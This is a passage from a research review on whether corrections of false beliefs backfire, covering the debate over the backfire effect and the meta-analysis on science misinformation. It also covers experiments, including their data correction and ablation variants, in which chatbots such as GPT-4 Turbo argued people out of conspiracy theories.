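In one example, he asked the model to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. It gave "home", "children" and "wedding" to Sara and "salary", "office" and "career" to John. After the follow-up question, it pointed out that it had used gender stereotypes and offered to redo the list. In another, it answered a medical question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist, and noted that the disease appeared to be fictional only after the follow-up question. In the third, it described the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people choose less readily when they have more options, but left out a large review that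 found almost no effect on average. It mentioned the controversy after the follow-up question.

The logic is the same as with people. A model may have learned about the counterevidence in training but left it out of its first reply, and a new prompt can draw it out. Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from other companies' models.

All three examples, though, began with a flawed answer, so they don't show what happens when the first answer is right. A model that finds fault with everything when challenged would do just as well on them. A test that could tell the difference would need both correct and incorrect first answers, and a count of how often the question improves the incorrect ones and spoils the correct ones.

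The demonstration also had no users, so it could not show whether the question improves people's decisions. If the question does improve the model's replies, people who rely on them will benefit by starting from a better answer, as they did with Pip's advice on sunk costs. Only a test without the AI could show whether they also pick up the habit of asking the question about their own first answers.

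## Whether corrections backfire

A correction gives people counterarguments that they would have to find themselves if they were asked to consider the opposite, and an AI can supply as many as they will read. Around 2010, though, researchers and journalists began to worry that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. If this were common, an AI would do more harm the more it argued.

### The weapons experiment

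The worry that corrections backfire comes largely from experiments on American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some versions of each article then corrected the claim.

In the best-known experiment, 130 students read about a 2004 speech in which George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and no active programme to make them just before the invasion. Students then rated their agreement with a long statement claiming that Iraq had an active programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons right before US forces arrived.

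Among conservatives, agreement rose from 32% without the correction to 64% with it. Among everyone else, it fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the rise a backfire effect. In their account, people who read something unwelcome think of arguments against it, and if they do this vigorously enough, they end up with more reasons for their view than before. Distrust of the media would explain the rise less easily, because people who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction.

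There were only 33 conservatives across the two groups, so the rise amounts to about five people. The wording may also have mattered. A student who has just read that there were no stockpiles could take this as a sign that Saddam had hidden them, which is part of the statement.

Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a simpler article and a simpler question, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had WMD. They suggested that conservative politicians had stopped relying on the WMD argument, that the war mattered less to conservatives by then, or that the new wording had changed the answers. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) note in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* that belief still rose among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Attributing the article to the New York Times or to Fox News made no detectable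 difference.

In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) reports that he and Reifler found backfire effects in two of the five experiments they ran. He complains that many people took their paper to show that all corrections are counterproductive, which they never claimed.

### The search for more cases

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for backfire on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues. These included polarised issues, on which people would be expected to be most defensive. None of the corrections triggered backfire.

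Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections produced a statistically significant improvement on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the other issues, the corrections had no clear effect, which is not the same as backfiring.

An early version of the study, covering 36 issues, did find one backfire. According to Poynter (2016), a journalism organisation, it again concerned WMD in Iraq, and it disappeared when the researchers used simpler phrasing. A second backfire on the same topic makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance alone, and more likely that the wording explains it.

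Nyhan and Reifler, whose best-known finding was the backfire effect, then joined Wood and Porter for another test, which corrected a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced misperceptions among both his supporters and his opponents. Nyhan now describes backfire as extremely rare.

### Defensiveness, familiarity and failure

People have used "backfire" for different results, and the remedies differ too.

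A worldview backfire effect is a rise in belief because a correction threatens someone's politics or identity. The review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it was reported almost exclusively in subgroups, and that these differed between studies. The subgroup was Republicans with a strong interest in politics in one study and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in another. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find one where belief rose by chance. When another researcher repeated a vaccine study with identical methods, the backfire effect did not reappear.

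In a familiarity backfire effect, a correction strengthens a myth by repeating it, even when readers don't feel threatened. People are more likely to believe claims they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The sentence "eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer" repeats the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer, so in theory it could make the myth more believable.

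The main evidence that repeating a myth can make a correction backfire is an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People who read the flyer had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who had not. Attempts to replicate the study failed, and *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson) could not reproduce a later report of backfire from vaccine myths either. A meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant difference between corrections that repeat the myth and corrections that don't. Some experiments found that repeating the myth just before the correction helps, perhaps because people notice the contradiction. These results are encouraging for AI dialogues, since a chatbot can hardly discuss a claim for several rounds without repeating it.

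Corrections more often fail than backfire. Belief may not change, or it may fall and then recover. People may also accept a correction but still rely on the false claim in later reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A failed correction wastes some effort, but it leaves people no worse off than if nothing had been said. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) therefore advises communicators not to withhold corrections for fear of backfire.

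But many false beliefs last for years. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan attributes this mainly to corrections whose effects fade, politicians and media who keep repeating the claim, and fact-checks that don't reach the people who need them. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

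Corrections can work in nearly every experiment and still do little to change public opinion, partly because laboratory experiments show the correction to every participant, while outside the laboratory many people may never see it.

### The dispute over science misinformation

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect.

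Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose that people who have never heard a false claim rate its truth at 10 out of 100, people who read it rate it at 50, and people who read it and then a correction rate it at 30. The correction effect is the difference between the last two groups, here 50 − 30 = 20 points in the right direction. The persistence effect is the difference between the corrected group and the people who never heard the claim, here 30 − 10 = 20 points of false belief that remained after the correction.

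Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a minus sign and pooled them with the correction effects to get what they called the debunking effect. In this example it is (20 − 20)/2 = 0, even though the correction removed half the damage. More generally, if misinformation raises belief by *m* and a correction removes a fraction *f* of that rise, then the average of the two effects is:

(*fm* − (1 − *f*)*m*)/2 = (2*f* − 1)*m*/2

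This is zero when *f* is one half, so a debunking effect of zero means corrections remove about half of the false belief, not that they do nothing.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, but nobody would conclude that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling measures of correction and of persisting false belief. They regard a claim as debunked only when people stop believing it, so any false belief that remains has to count against the correction. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so using one alone would have discarded much of the data. Their preregistered aim was to find out when corrections work better or worse, not to estimate an average.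 They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions, which looked more balanced in the pooled data. Studies of correction seemed to be missing weak corrections, while studies of persistence seemed to be missing cases where little false belief remained.

That last argument is weak, because two opposite biases can produce a symmetrical graph without cancelling exactly. The pooled average also depends on how many studies of each kind exist.

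Chan and Albarracín found coding mistakes and corrected their analysis, so the numbers in this dispute are easy to mix up. The preprint of *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation* quotes their original average, while the published version quotes the corrected one.

| Cohen's d | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.43) | Debunking effect | Original analysis, 74 studies and 205 effects |
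| 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) | Debunking effect | Corrected analysis, 75 studies and 245 effects |
| 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) | Correction effect alone | Corrected analysis, Chan and Albarracín's estimate |
| 0.48 | Correction effect alone | Corrected data, Simmons's estimate |
| −0.39 | Persistence effect alone | Corrected data, Simmons's estimate |

The two estimates of the correction effect differ because Simmons used a model that allows for several effects from the same study. Taken at face value, his figures imply that corrections removed about 55% of the false belief (0.48/(0.48 + 0.39)). This is only a rough estimate because many studies measured just one of the two effects, and Simmons advises against citing averages of such different experiments.

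Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results but found that the debunking effect became statistically significant under some other methods, so the original null result depends on the method used.

The two sides also disagree about how other researchers read the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues say 18 of 52 citing papers used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín accept only six, mostly because they exclude papers that cited the debunking effect and not the correction effect. But the excluded papers seem to support Butler and colleagues' complaint, since a reader who sees that debunking is "not successful" will naturally conclude that corrections don't work.

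Butler and colleagues agree with Chan and Albarracín that corrections reduce belief in false claims about science but usually don't eliminate it. Butler and colleagues are right on the main point, that a correction is better than none, but as Chan and Albarracín rightly note, a modest improvement may be too small to change what people do.

Their reply also calls a negative debunking effect backfire, which is misleading. If the correction in the example had lowered belief only from 50 to 40, the correction effect would be 10, the persistence effect 30 and the average −10. By their definition the correction would have backfired, even though it lowered belief in the claim.

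### Why some corrected people always believe more

Even when a correction works for everyone, some people will rate the false claim higher afterwards, because ratings are noisy. Someone whose real belief is about 50 may answer 40 one day and 60 the next.

Suppose 90 people all have a real belief of 50, and each rating is equally likely to be 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high. The errors in the first and second ratings then have nine equally likely combinations. Now suppose a correction lowers everyone's real belief by 10 points.

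| Change due to noise | People out of 90 | Measured change without a correction | Measured change with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10 | −20 | −30 |
| −10 | 20 | −10 | −20 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| +10 | 20 | +10 | 0 |
| +20 | 10 | +20 | +10 |

After the correction, ten of the 90 people appear more convinced than before, although it lowered their real belief as much as everyone else's. A researcher without a control group might report that the correction backfired for 11% of participants. But without any correction, 30 of the 90 would have given a higher rating the second time, so the correction reduced the number of people whose ratings rose.

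All ten of those people gave a first rating that was too low. A study limited to people with low first ratings would find that a third of them had "backfired". This is regression to the mean again, and it can make a backfire effect appear in a subgroup where none exists.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and to rate them again three weeks later. Some people read a correction after each first rating and the rest did not. In the first experiment, with 388 people, ratings rose by two points or more in 12.65% of cases with a correction and 24.03% without one. The second experiment, with 532 people, found about 14% and 25%. (The paper's text attaches those two figures to the wrong groups, but it also states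 that the uncorrected group had the higher rate.)

Seeing a false claim twice made people believe it slightly more, so the uncorrected group was an imperfect baseline. The researchers therefore also compared corrected people's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, and corrected people still believed the claims much less. The one exception was the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Its rating was higher after the correction in one experiment, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for testing 21 claims.

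Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims with less reliable ratings, meaning that people's second ratings matched their first less closely even when nothing had happened in between. The correlations between reliability and backfiring were −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important or believed strongly, although defensiveness should affect those claims most. Low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that a question was badly written, because people may not have a settled opinion on a topic such as Marmite.

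A 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that researchers had reported backfire on 37% of measures that used a single question, but on only 8% of measures that combined several. Measures that combine several questions tend to be more reliable.

With one noisy question and only 33 conservatives, the two groups in the original WMD study could easily have differed by chance. Regression to the mean does not explain the result, because Nyhan and Reifler had a randomised control group and asked each student only once.

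Even with a control group, a low overall rate of increased belief can't rule out a small group for whom the correction backfires. Suppose the correction in the example really raises belief by 10 points in nine of the 90 people and lowers it by 10 in the other 81. On average, 15 people would then give a higher rating than before, half as many as without a correction. To find the small group, researchers would have to say in advance who belongs to it and compare those people with similar people in the control group.

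### Corrections from an AI

AI dialogues are a demanding test of whether corrections backfire, because the AI argues against a belief the participant chose and continues when the participant objects. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues described earlier, average belief in the focal conspiracy theory fell far more when the AI argued against it than in the control group, so the corrections did not backfire on average. AI dialogues have also lowered belief among people who began very sure of their theory.

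The average doesn't show how many people's belief ratings rose. That number would need to be compared with the same figure from the control group, since some of those people would also have given higher ratings after chatting about cats and dogs. People who start at 100 can't go any higher, so a backfire among them could show up only as greater resistance or anger.

The clearest harm from an AI so far probably came from people accepting its advice, as with Pip's advice about the decoy in BIT's trial. A study that looked only for defensive users would miss this kind of harm, which could grow as people trust their assistants more.

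## AI dialogues that challenge conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories ought to be among the hardest false beliefs to correct. Many psychologists think people adopt them to meet emotional needs, such as feeling in control or unique. If so, evidence against a theory would do little to weaken belief in it. But corrections may also fail simply because a standard rebuttal doesn't address the evidence that convinced a particular believer. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons.

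In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether an LLM could reduce conspiracy beliefs by responding to each person's own evidence. The same team reused the design two years later in *Just the Facts*. In 2026 they corrected the 2024 data, which changed the sample sizes.

### The procedure

After the correction, the two experiments had 748 and 1,346 participants, all American adults paid to take online surveys. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then explained the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, summarised the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only participants who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or higher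 and accepted the AI's summary as accurate.

Participants were then randomly assigned to one of two kinds of conversation. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the theory. The person's written reasons served as the opening message, so the AI's first reply could address them. The three-round conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The model could not search the web, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words. In the control group, the AI talked about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, and afterwards each person rated the same sentence again.

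The first experiment began with a questionnaire on 15 well-known conspiracy theories. This may have prompted more people to name one, so the researchers left it out of the second experiment. They also disabled copying and pasting in that experiment to stop participants from having a chatbot write their answers.

In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) describes his conversation with DebunkBot, a public online version of the researchers' system. He argued that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, pointing out that the Wuhan virology institute was close to the first outbreak. The bot praised his openness to other perspectives and agreed that the coincidence naturally raised questions, then argued against the theory at length. When he brought up trust in large organisations and bias among scientists, it called these important points and continued its argument. Three quarters of the way through,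 he felt the conversation was making no progress and asked for the one piece of evidence that most damaged the theory. He found the reply more convincing than anything else the bot had told him.

Dollman thought the bot was too reactive, because it answered his points as they came up and gave its best evidence only when he asked for it. Tailoring a rebuttal to the believer's own reasons may have this drawback. The design is also awkward for the topic he chose, the origin of the virus, which is still in dispute, because the bot was instructed to argue against whatever theory the person had named.

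### How far belief fell

The effect sizes in this table come from the 2024 analysis, before the correction.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after screening (corrected) | 748 | 1,346 |
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, treatment group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
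| Fall as a share of starting belief, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

News coverage usually reported the result as a 20% fall in belief. That figure is relative, so someone who starts at 80 ends at 64 and still leans toward believing the theory. It also describes only the treatment groups. After subtracting the change in the control groups, the fall is about 20% in the first experiment and 16.5% in the second.

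In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they had come to think their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The rest of the treatment group either became less sure of their theory or did not change their view. Only 1.8% of participants dropped out, with no clear difference between the groups.

The researchers ran a supplementary study with people from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention. Belief fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group, so the effect doesn't depend on unusually careful participants.

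Participants in the first experiment rated their theory again after 10 days and two months. Neither rating differed reliably from the one they gave right after the conversation. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points (95% interval −2.24 to 2.31), so close to 100% of the initial effect remained.

The authors originally reported that 14% of participants did not return for the follow-ups, and calculated that the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original belief. In *Just the Facts*, however, Costello and colleagues report that about 78% of each group completed the first follow-up, a loss of about 22%. The 12.7-point estimate fits the larger loss better, since 78% of 16.8 points is 13.1 and 86% is 14.4. Most of the effect remains with either figure.

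### People with entrenched beliefs

A fall in average belief could come entirely from people who were only half convinced at the start. As one of several checks on this, the researchers asked participants how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. The effect was smaller for people who rated the theory as more important. Among those who gave the highest rating, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, less than half the average effect in either experiment. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect for these people could be close to zero.

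The dialogues had a larger effect on other groups of committed believers. People in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories on the questionnaire, lowered their belief by 9.1 points more than similar people in the control group. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. When the team repeated the treatment with GPT-5.2, it lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who considered their theory very important and by 14.7 points among everyone else.

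These results suggest that evidence can persuade at least some committed believers. But "entrenched" here means a high rating on a survey. The studies did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or attend their events, and who might lose friends by changing their minds.

### Whether the AI's arguments were true

An AI could also lower belief in a conspiracy theory by making up evidence against it. The researchers therefore hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a set of example conversations, which covered the 11 most common kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant.

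Finding only one bad claim among 128 is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the claims were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 4%. The check also covered only the most common kinds of theory, and a model without web access may know much less about obscure ones. Even true claims could still be one-sided, because the AI had instructions to persuade and no reason to mention the best evidence for the other side.

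About 26 participants (1.2% of the sample) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had the same instructions to talk them out of it, but their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, with a very wide interval from −39 to 52. The difference from the effect on other theories was statistically clear, which is encouraging, but 26 people are far too few to establish that the AI does not weaken true beliefs.

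### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026, Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice warning readers about possible problems in the article while the editors look into them. According to the notice, the researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce from the public data. They found that their analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They sent Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Science was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

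*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* was updated with final corrected data on 29 September 2026. The first experiment now has 748 screened participants instead of 774, and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave both belief ratings. The original abstract reported 2,190 participants. The revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20%. Corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials have also been prepared for the article.

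To estimate how much such errors could matter, suppose all 26 people who disappeared from the first experiment had been in the treatment group and had each lowered their belief by 60 points. Removing them would reduce the treatment group's average fall by about 2.5 points, leaving most of the effect in place. This estimate is rough, because a net loss of 26 could result from larger numbers of people being added and removed. However, the screening criteria depend on answers people gave before the conversation, so applying them differently should not favour either group.

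The article also described a different method of calculating standard errors from the one in the original code, and the correction keeps the code's method. The choice of method affects the width of the intervals but not the estimated fall.

New experiments are stronger evidence than a repaired analysis because they don't rely on the faulty dataset. Brendan Nyhan, whose research started the debate about backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original team's replication with GPT-5.2 found an effect of about 13 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (2026) used the same design with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and theories about health, and also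 found that conversations lowered belief. The effect therefore looks real and isn't limited to GPT-4 Turbo, though the exact figures from 2024 are less certain.

Nyhan also said that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting an article. That might have caught these errors. The study won a major prize from the journal's publisher in February 2026, a few months before the notice appeared.

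### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Someone who has just spent eight minutes with an AI that disputes their theory can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. They may lower their rating to be agreeable or to avoid looking stubborn. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because nobody disputed its members' theories, so they felt no such pressure.

The two-month follow-up counts against this explanation, since politeness should wear off. It isn't decisive, because the same researchers asked the same question and people may have remembered their earlier answers.

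*Just the Facts* provides better evidence on whether people reported less belief just to be polite. When the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief did not fall any further, even though the warning made the study's purpose clear. When the AI called the theory false but was instructed not to use evidence, belief fell by only about a third as much as usual. If both versions of the AI put people under similar pressure to agree, politeness can explain at most that third, which also includes regression to the mean and any real persuasion.

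Participants who named true conspiracies talked to the same persuasive AI and rated their belief a second time, so a wish to please should have lowered their ratings too. Their ratings didn't fall, but there were so few of these participants that this adds only a little evidence against that explanation.

### A sentence written by the AI

Participants rated the AI's summary of their theory rather than their own wording, and the summary could include the evidence they had mentioned. Suppose the summary is "NASA faked the moon landing, as the waving flag shows", and the AI explains that a horizontal rod held the flag out. A participant might then give the summary a lower rating because the part about the flag is wrong, while remaining just as sure that NASA faked the landing.

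The first experiment provides a check on this. For 303 participants, the theory they named closely resembled one of the 15 on the opening questionnaire, whose wording was the same for everyone. They rated that statement before and after the conversation, and belief in it fell by 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.6.

That is lower than the 16.8 points for the AI-written sentences, so some of the larger figure may reflect people conceding a detail. The gap could also be due to chance or to the kinds of theory on the questionnaire. But most of the effect remains when the AI has no part in writing the question. In *Just the Facts*, leaving people's evidence out of the sentence made no detectable difference.

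A related worry is that the AI classified which beliefs counted as conspiracy theories. In the Claude study, the researchers compared the model's classifications with human ones on a tenth of their data and found substantial agreement. A few doubtful cases would make it less clear what "conspiracy belief" means in these studies, but would not by themselves create a difference between randomly assigned groups.

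### Who takes part

Paid survey-takers differ from other believers in ways that probably help the AI. They are used to reading text on a screen, and they have a financial reason to finish. The first experiment also screened out about 6% of people because their writing was incoherent or careless. This screening makes sense because the method depends on people explaining their reasons, but it removes those who would have given the AI the least to respond to.

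Costello and colleagues note that participants in *Just the Facts* enrolled without knowing they would discuss conspiracy theories, and that relatively few left when they found out. The sample is therefore less self-selected than the phrase "online volunteers" suggests. Outside a study, however, the 2024 article describes it as quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

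More than 30,000 people had visited the public website by January 2025, but the vast majority did not finish a conversation, and about a third of those who did refused to share their data. Those who finished and shared their data differed greatly from the American public. Dollman found that 89% were white, 68% leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than only a high school diploma.

Among these visitors, 61% were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% did not change and 17% were more certain. Without a control group, we can't treat the 17% as a backfire rate, and some visitors were clearly there to provoke the bot. The 23% includes people who gave a rating of 0 both times and so never believed the theory they had entered. They made up about 6% of the whole sample. We therefore can't use the website's data to estimate how large the effect is among unpaid users. The data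 do suggest that an open invitation to have a theory debunked attracts mostly educated people who are curious about the technology, and few of the believers whom researchers most want to reach.

### What an average leaves out

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise this line of research for relying too much on randomised trials. They conclude that a trial cannot control the intervention when a chatbot delivers it. In a normal trial, everyone in the treatment group gets the same leaflet or video. With the chatbot, one paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words of argument, and no two conversations were the same. In the transcripts, the chatbot also often used, without being told to, techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions and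 reflective listening.

Each participant has a different conversation with the AI, which makes the result harder to explain but does not make the estimate wrong. A trial of private tutoring can show that pupils with a tutor learn more on average, even though every lesson is different. The estimate here is the average effect of talking to this model with these instructions. A different model or prompt might do better or worse, so it is sensible to recommend that researchers publish the full prompt and the exact model version, and test whether the effect survives changes to either.

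The transcripts also show that some participants were furious, which the average result does not reveal. One refused to keep arguing with a computer, and another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires". Others dismissed the chatbot as naive, or as a model that believes whatever official sources tell it. Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations may have reinforced these people's beliefs and could leave them with a lasting distrust of AI systems.

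We can't tell from the transcripts whether the conversations strengthened anyone's belief, because an angry message shows only that someone disliked the conversation. Distrust of AI is a separate harm that a belief rating wouldn't measure. Someone could be no more convinced of their theory but less willing to consult a chatbot about their health. Researchers could ask about this in a follow-up survey at little cost.

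Wardle and colleagues also think participants need a more careful debriefing. Participants in the 2024 study learned about the limitations of generative AI at the end, but a standard explanation may do little to help someone who leaves angry or more convinced of the conspiracy theory. Wardle's group suggests checking on such people later, and possibly excluding those who seem especially likely to become more entrenched. Exclusion would be difficult because nobody has found a reliable way to identify these people in advance. It would also remove the participants who could show whether the harm exists.

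Privacy is a more immediate problem. The researchers published all participants' conversations, including those of people they had left out of the analysis. They redacted personal information, and the consent form said they might share data without identifying details. But people wrote at length about their politics, health and what had shaped their views, and a long personal story can identify someone even without a name.

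Sharing data publicly also helps expose errors, as it did when problems with the 2024 article's public data revealed mistakes in the article. The September release suggests a compromise. It contains the ratings and screening records but no free text, and Costello and colleagues describe it as deidentified, not anonymous, because an unusual combination of answers could still identify someone. Researchers can check the main result using only the ratings, so journals could require the ratings to be public and give access to transcripts only on request.

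## Which parts of the dialogue change minds

In the experiments described so far, participants who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot read evidence against it. They also spent several minutes with a patient, polite machine that may have seemed impartial, and they rated the same belief twice. Any of these could have lowered the second rating. If the evidence causes most of the drop, an assistant needs accurate knowledge more than a pleasant manner, and a well-informed person might get the same result.

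### Four explanations

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues consider four explanations for why the dialogues change minds. The simplest is that people respond to evidence. Believers have particular reasons for their theory, and an LLM can answer those reasons for almost any theory. Few human debunkers can, since someone who has studied the collapse of the Twin Towers may know nothing about the Kennedy assassination.

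Another explanation is that participants trusted the AI because it was a machine. They were told it was neutral, and people may defer to a source that seems objective, regardless of its arguments. But people can also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, so it isn't clear that being an AI helps.

The experience of dialogue might matter too. People may become less defensive when someone listens without judging them. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, respectful conversations with voters, is partly based on this idea. Alternatively, the chatbot's long replies and answers to every objection may wear people down.

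Finally, the effect could be partly an artefact of measurement. Participants explained their evidence just before the first rating, which might have changed that rating. And, as described earlier, the sentence they rated could include this evidence.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

If a part of the dialogue is necessary, removing it should shrink the dialogue's effect. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 American conspiracy believers to the standard dialogue with GPT-4 or to one of seven variants that each changed one feature. In a second experiment, 903 people had the standard dialogue with GPT-5.2, read a single message from it, or talked to it about an unrelated topic.

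| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | | 10.9 | |
| Inform only | AI had to give accurate information, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | AI had to be as brief as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
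| Announced aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
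| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | | 14.6 | |
| Single message | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Control | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

A negative difference means belief fell less than in the standard dialogue. The differences adjust for people's starting beliefs, so they don't exactly equal one fall minus another.

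In the first experiment, only the no-facts version was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The debate version and the announced aim made the AI look less neutral, but belief fell by about as much as it did with the standard dialogue. The two changes to the measurement made no detectable difference either.

The inform-only and short-reply versions also turned out to test rapport, because in both the AI rebutted the person's claims nearly as much as in the standard dialogue but did much less to validate their feelings or find common ground. The short replies totaled 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the standard dialogue. Halving the length did not help people hold on to their beliefs, which suggests that the long replies were not changing minds by wearing people down.

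### Persuasion without facts

In the no-facts version, GPT-4 had to make clear that it thought the theory was false without using "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other appeals to reason. It mostly used stories, comparisons and appeals to feelings. It asked one participant, who believed that the US government had orchestrated the September 11 attacks, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. That participant's belief rating stayed at 60. The approach did not fail with everyone, though. Another participant thought the moon landing was fake, and their rating fell from 83 to 39 after GPT-4 compared the theory to a thrilling book or film.

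An earlier version of the paper, covering only the first experiment, described this result as a null effect (Costello and colleagues). The current version reports an average fall of 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.3. The first experiment had no group that talked about something unrelated, so part of that fall may have happened anyway. Subtracting the second experiment's control change from the falls with and without facts leaves 9.5 and 2.4 points respectively, so persuasion without facts had about a quarter of the usual effect. This estimate is rough because the control group comes from a different experiment.

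Reasoning may explain part of even that quarter, because the AI sometimes included arguments in its stories. It asked one participant to think about how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a worldwide group keeping one for centuries, which is a standard argument against large conspiracies. The participant's rating fell from 75 to 50.

The no-facts version also removed several things at once, including specific facts, cited sources and reasoning, so the result can't show which of them matters most. The AI's replies may also have been less relevant. When participants explained their reactions afterwards, 24% in this group complained that the AI had gone off topic or been superficial, compared with 4% in the other groups. Someone who describes their evidence and gets a story about hidden treasure in reply may feel that the AI is dodging the question. Part of the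 lost effect could therefore come from irrelevant replies rather than from the missing evidence.

### What these comparisons could miss

Most variants had only about 130 participants, so each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect of 10.9 points. If the AI's apparent neutrality accounted for 3 of those points, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

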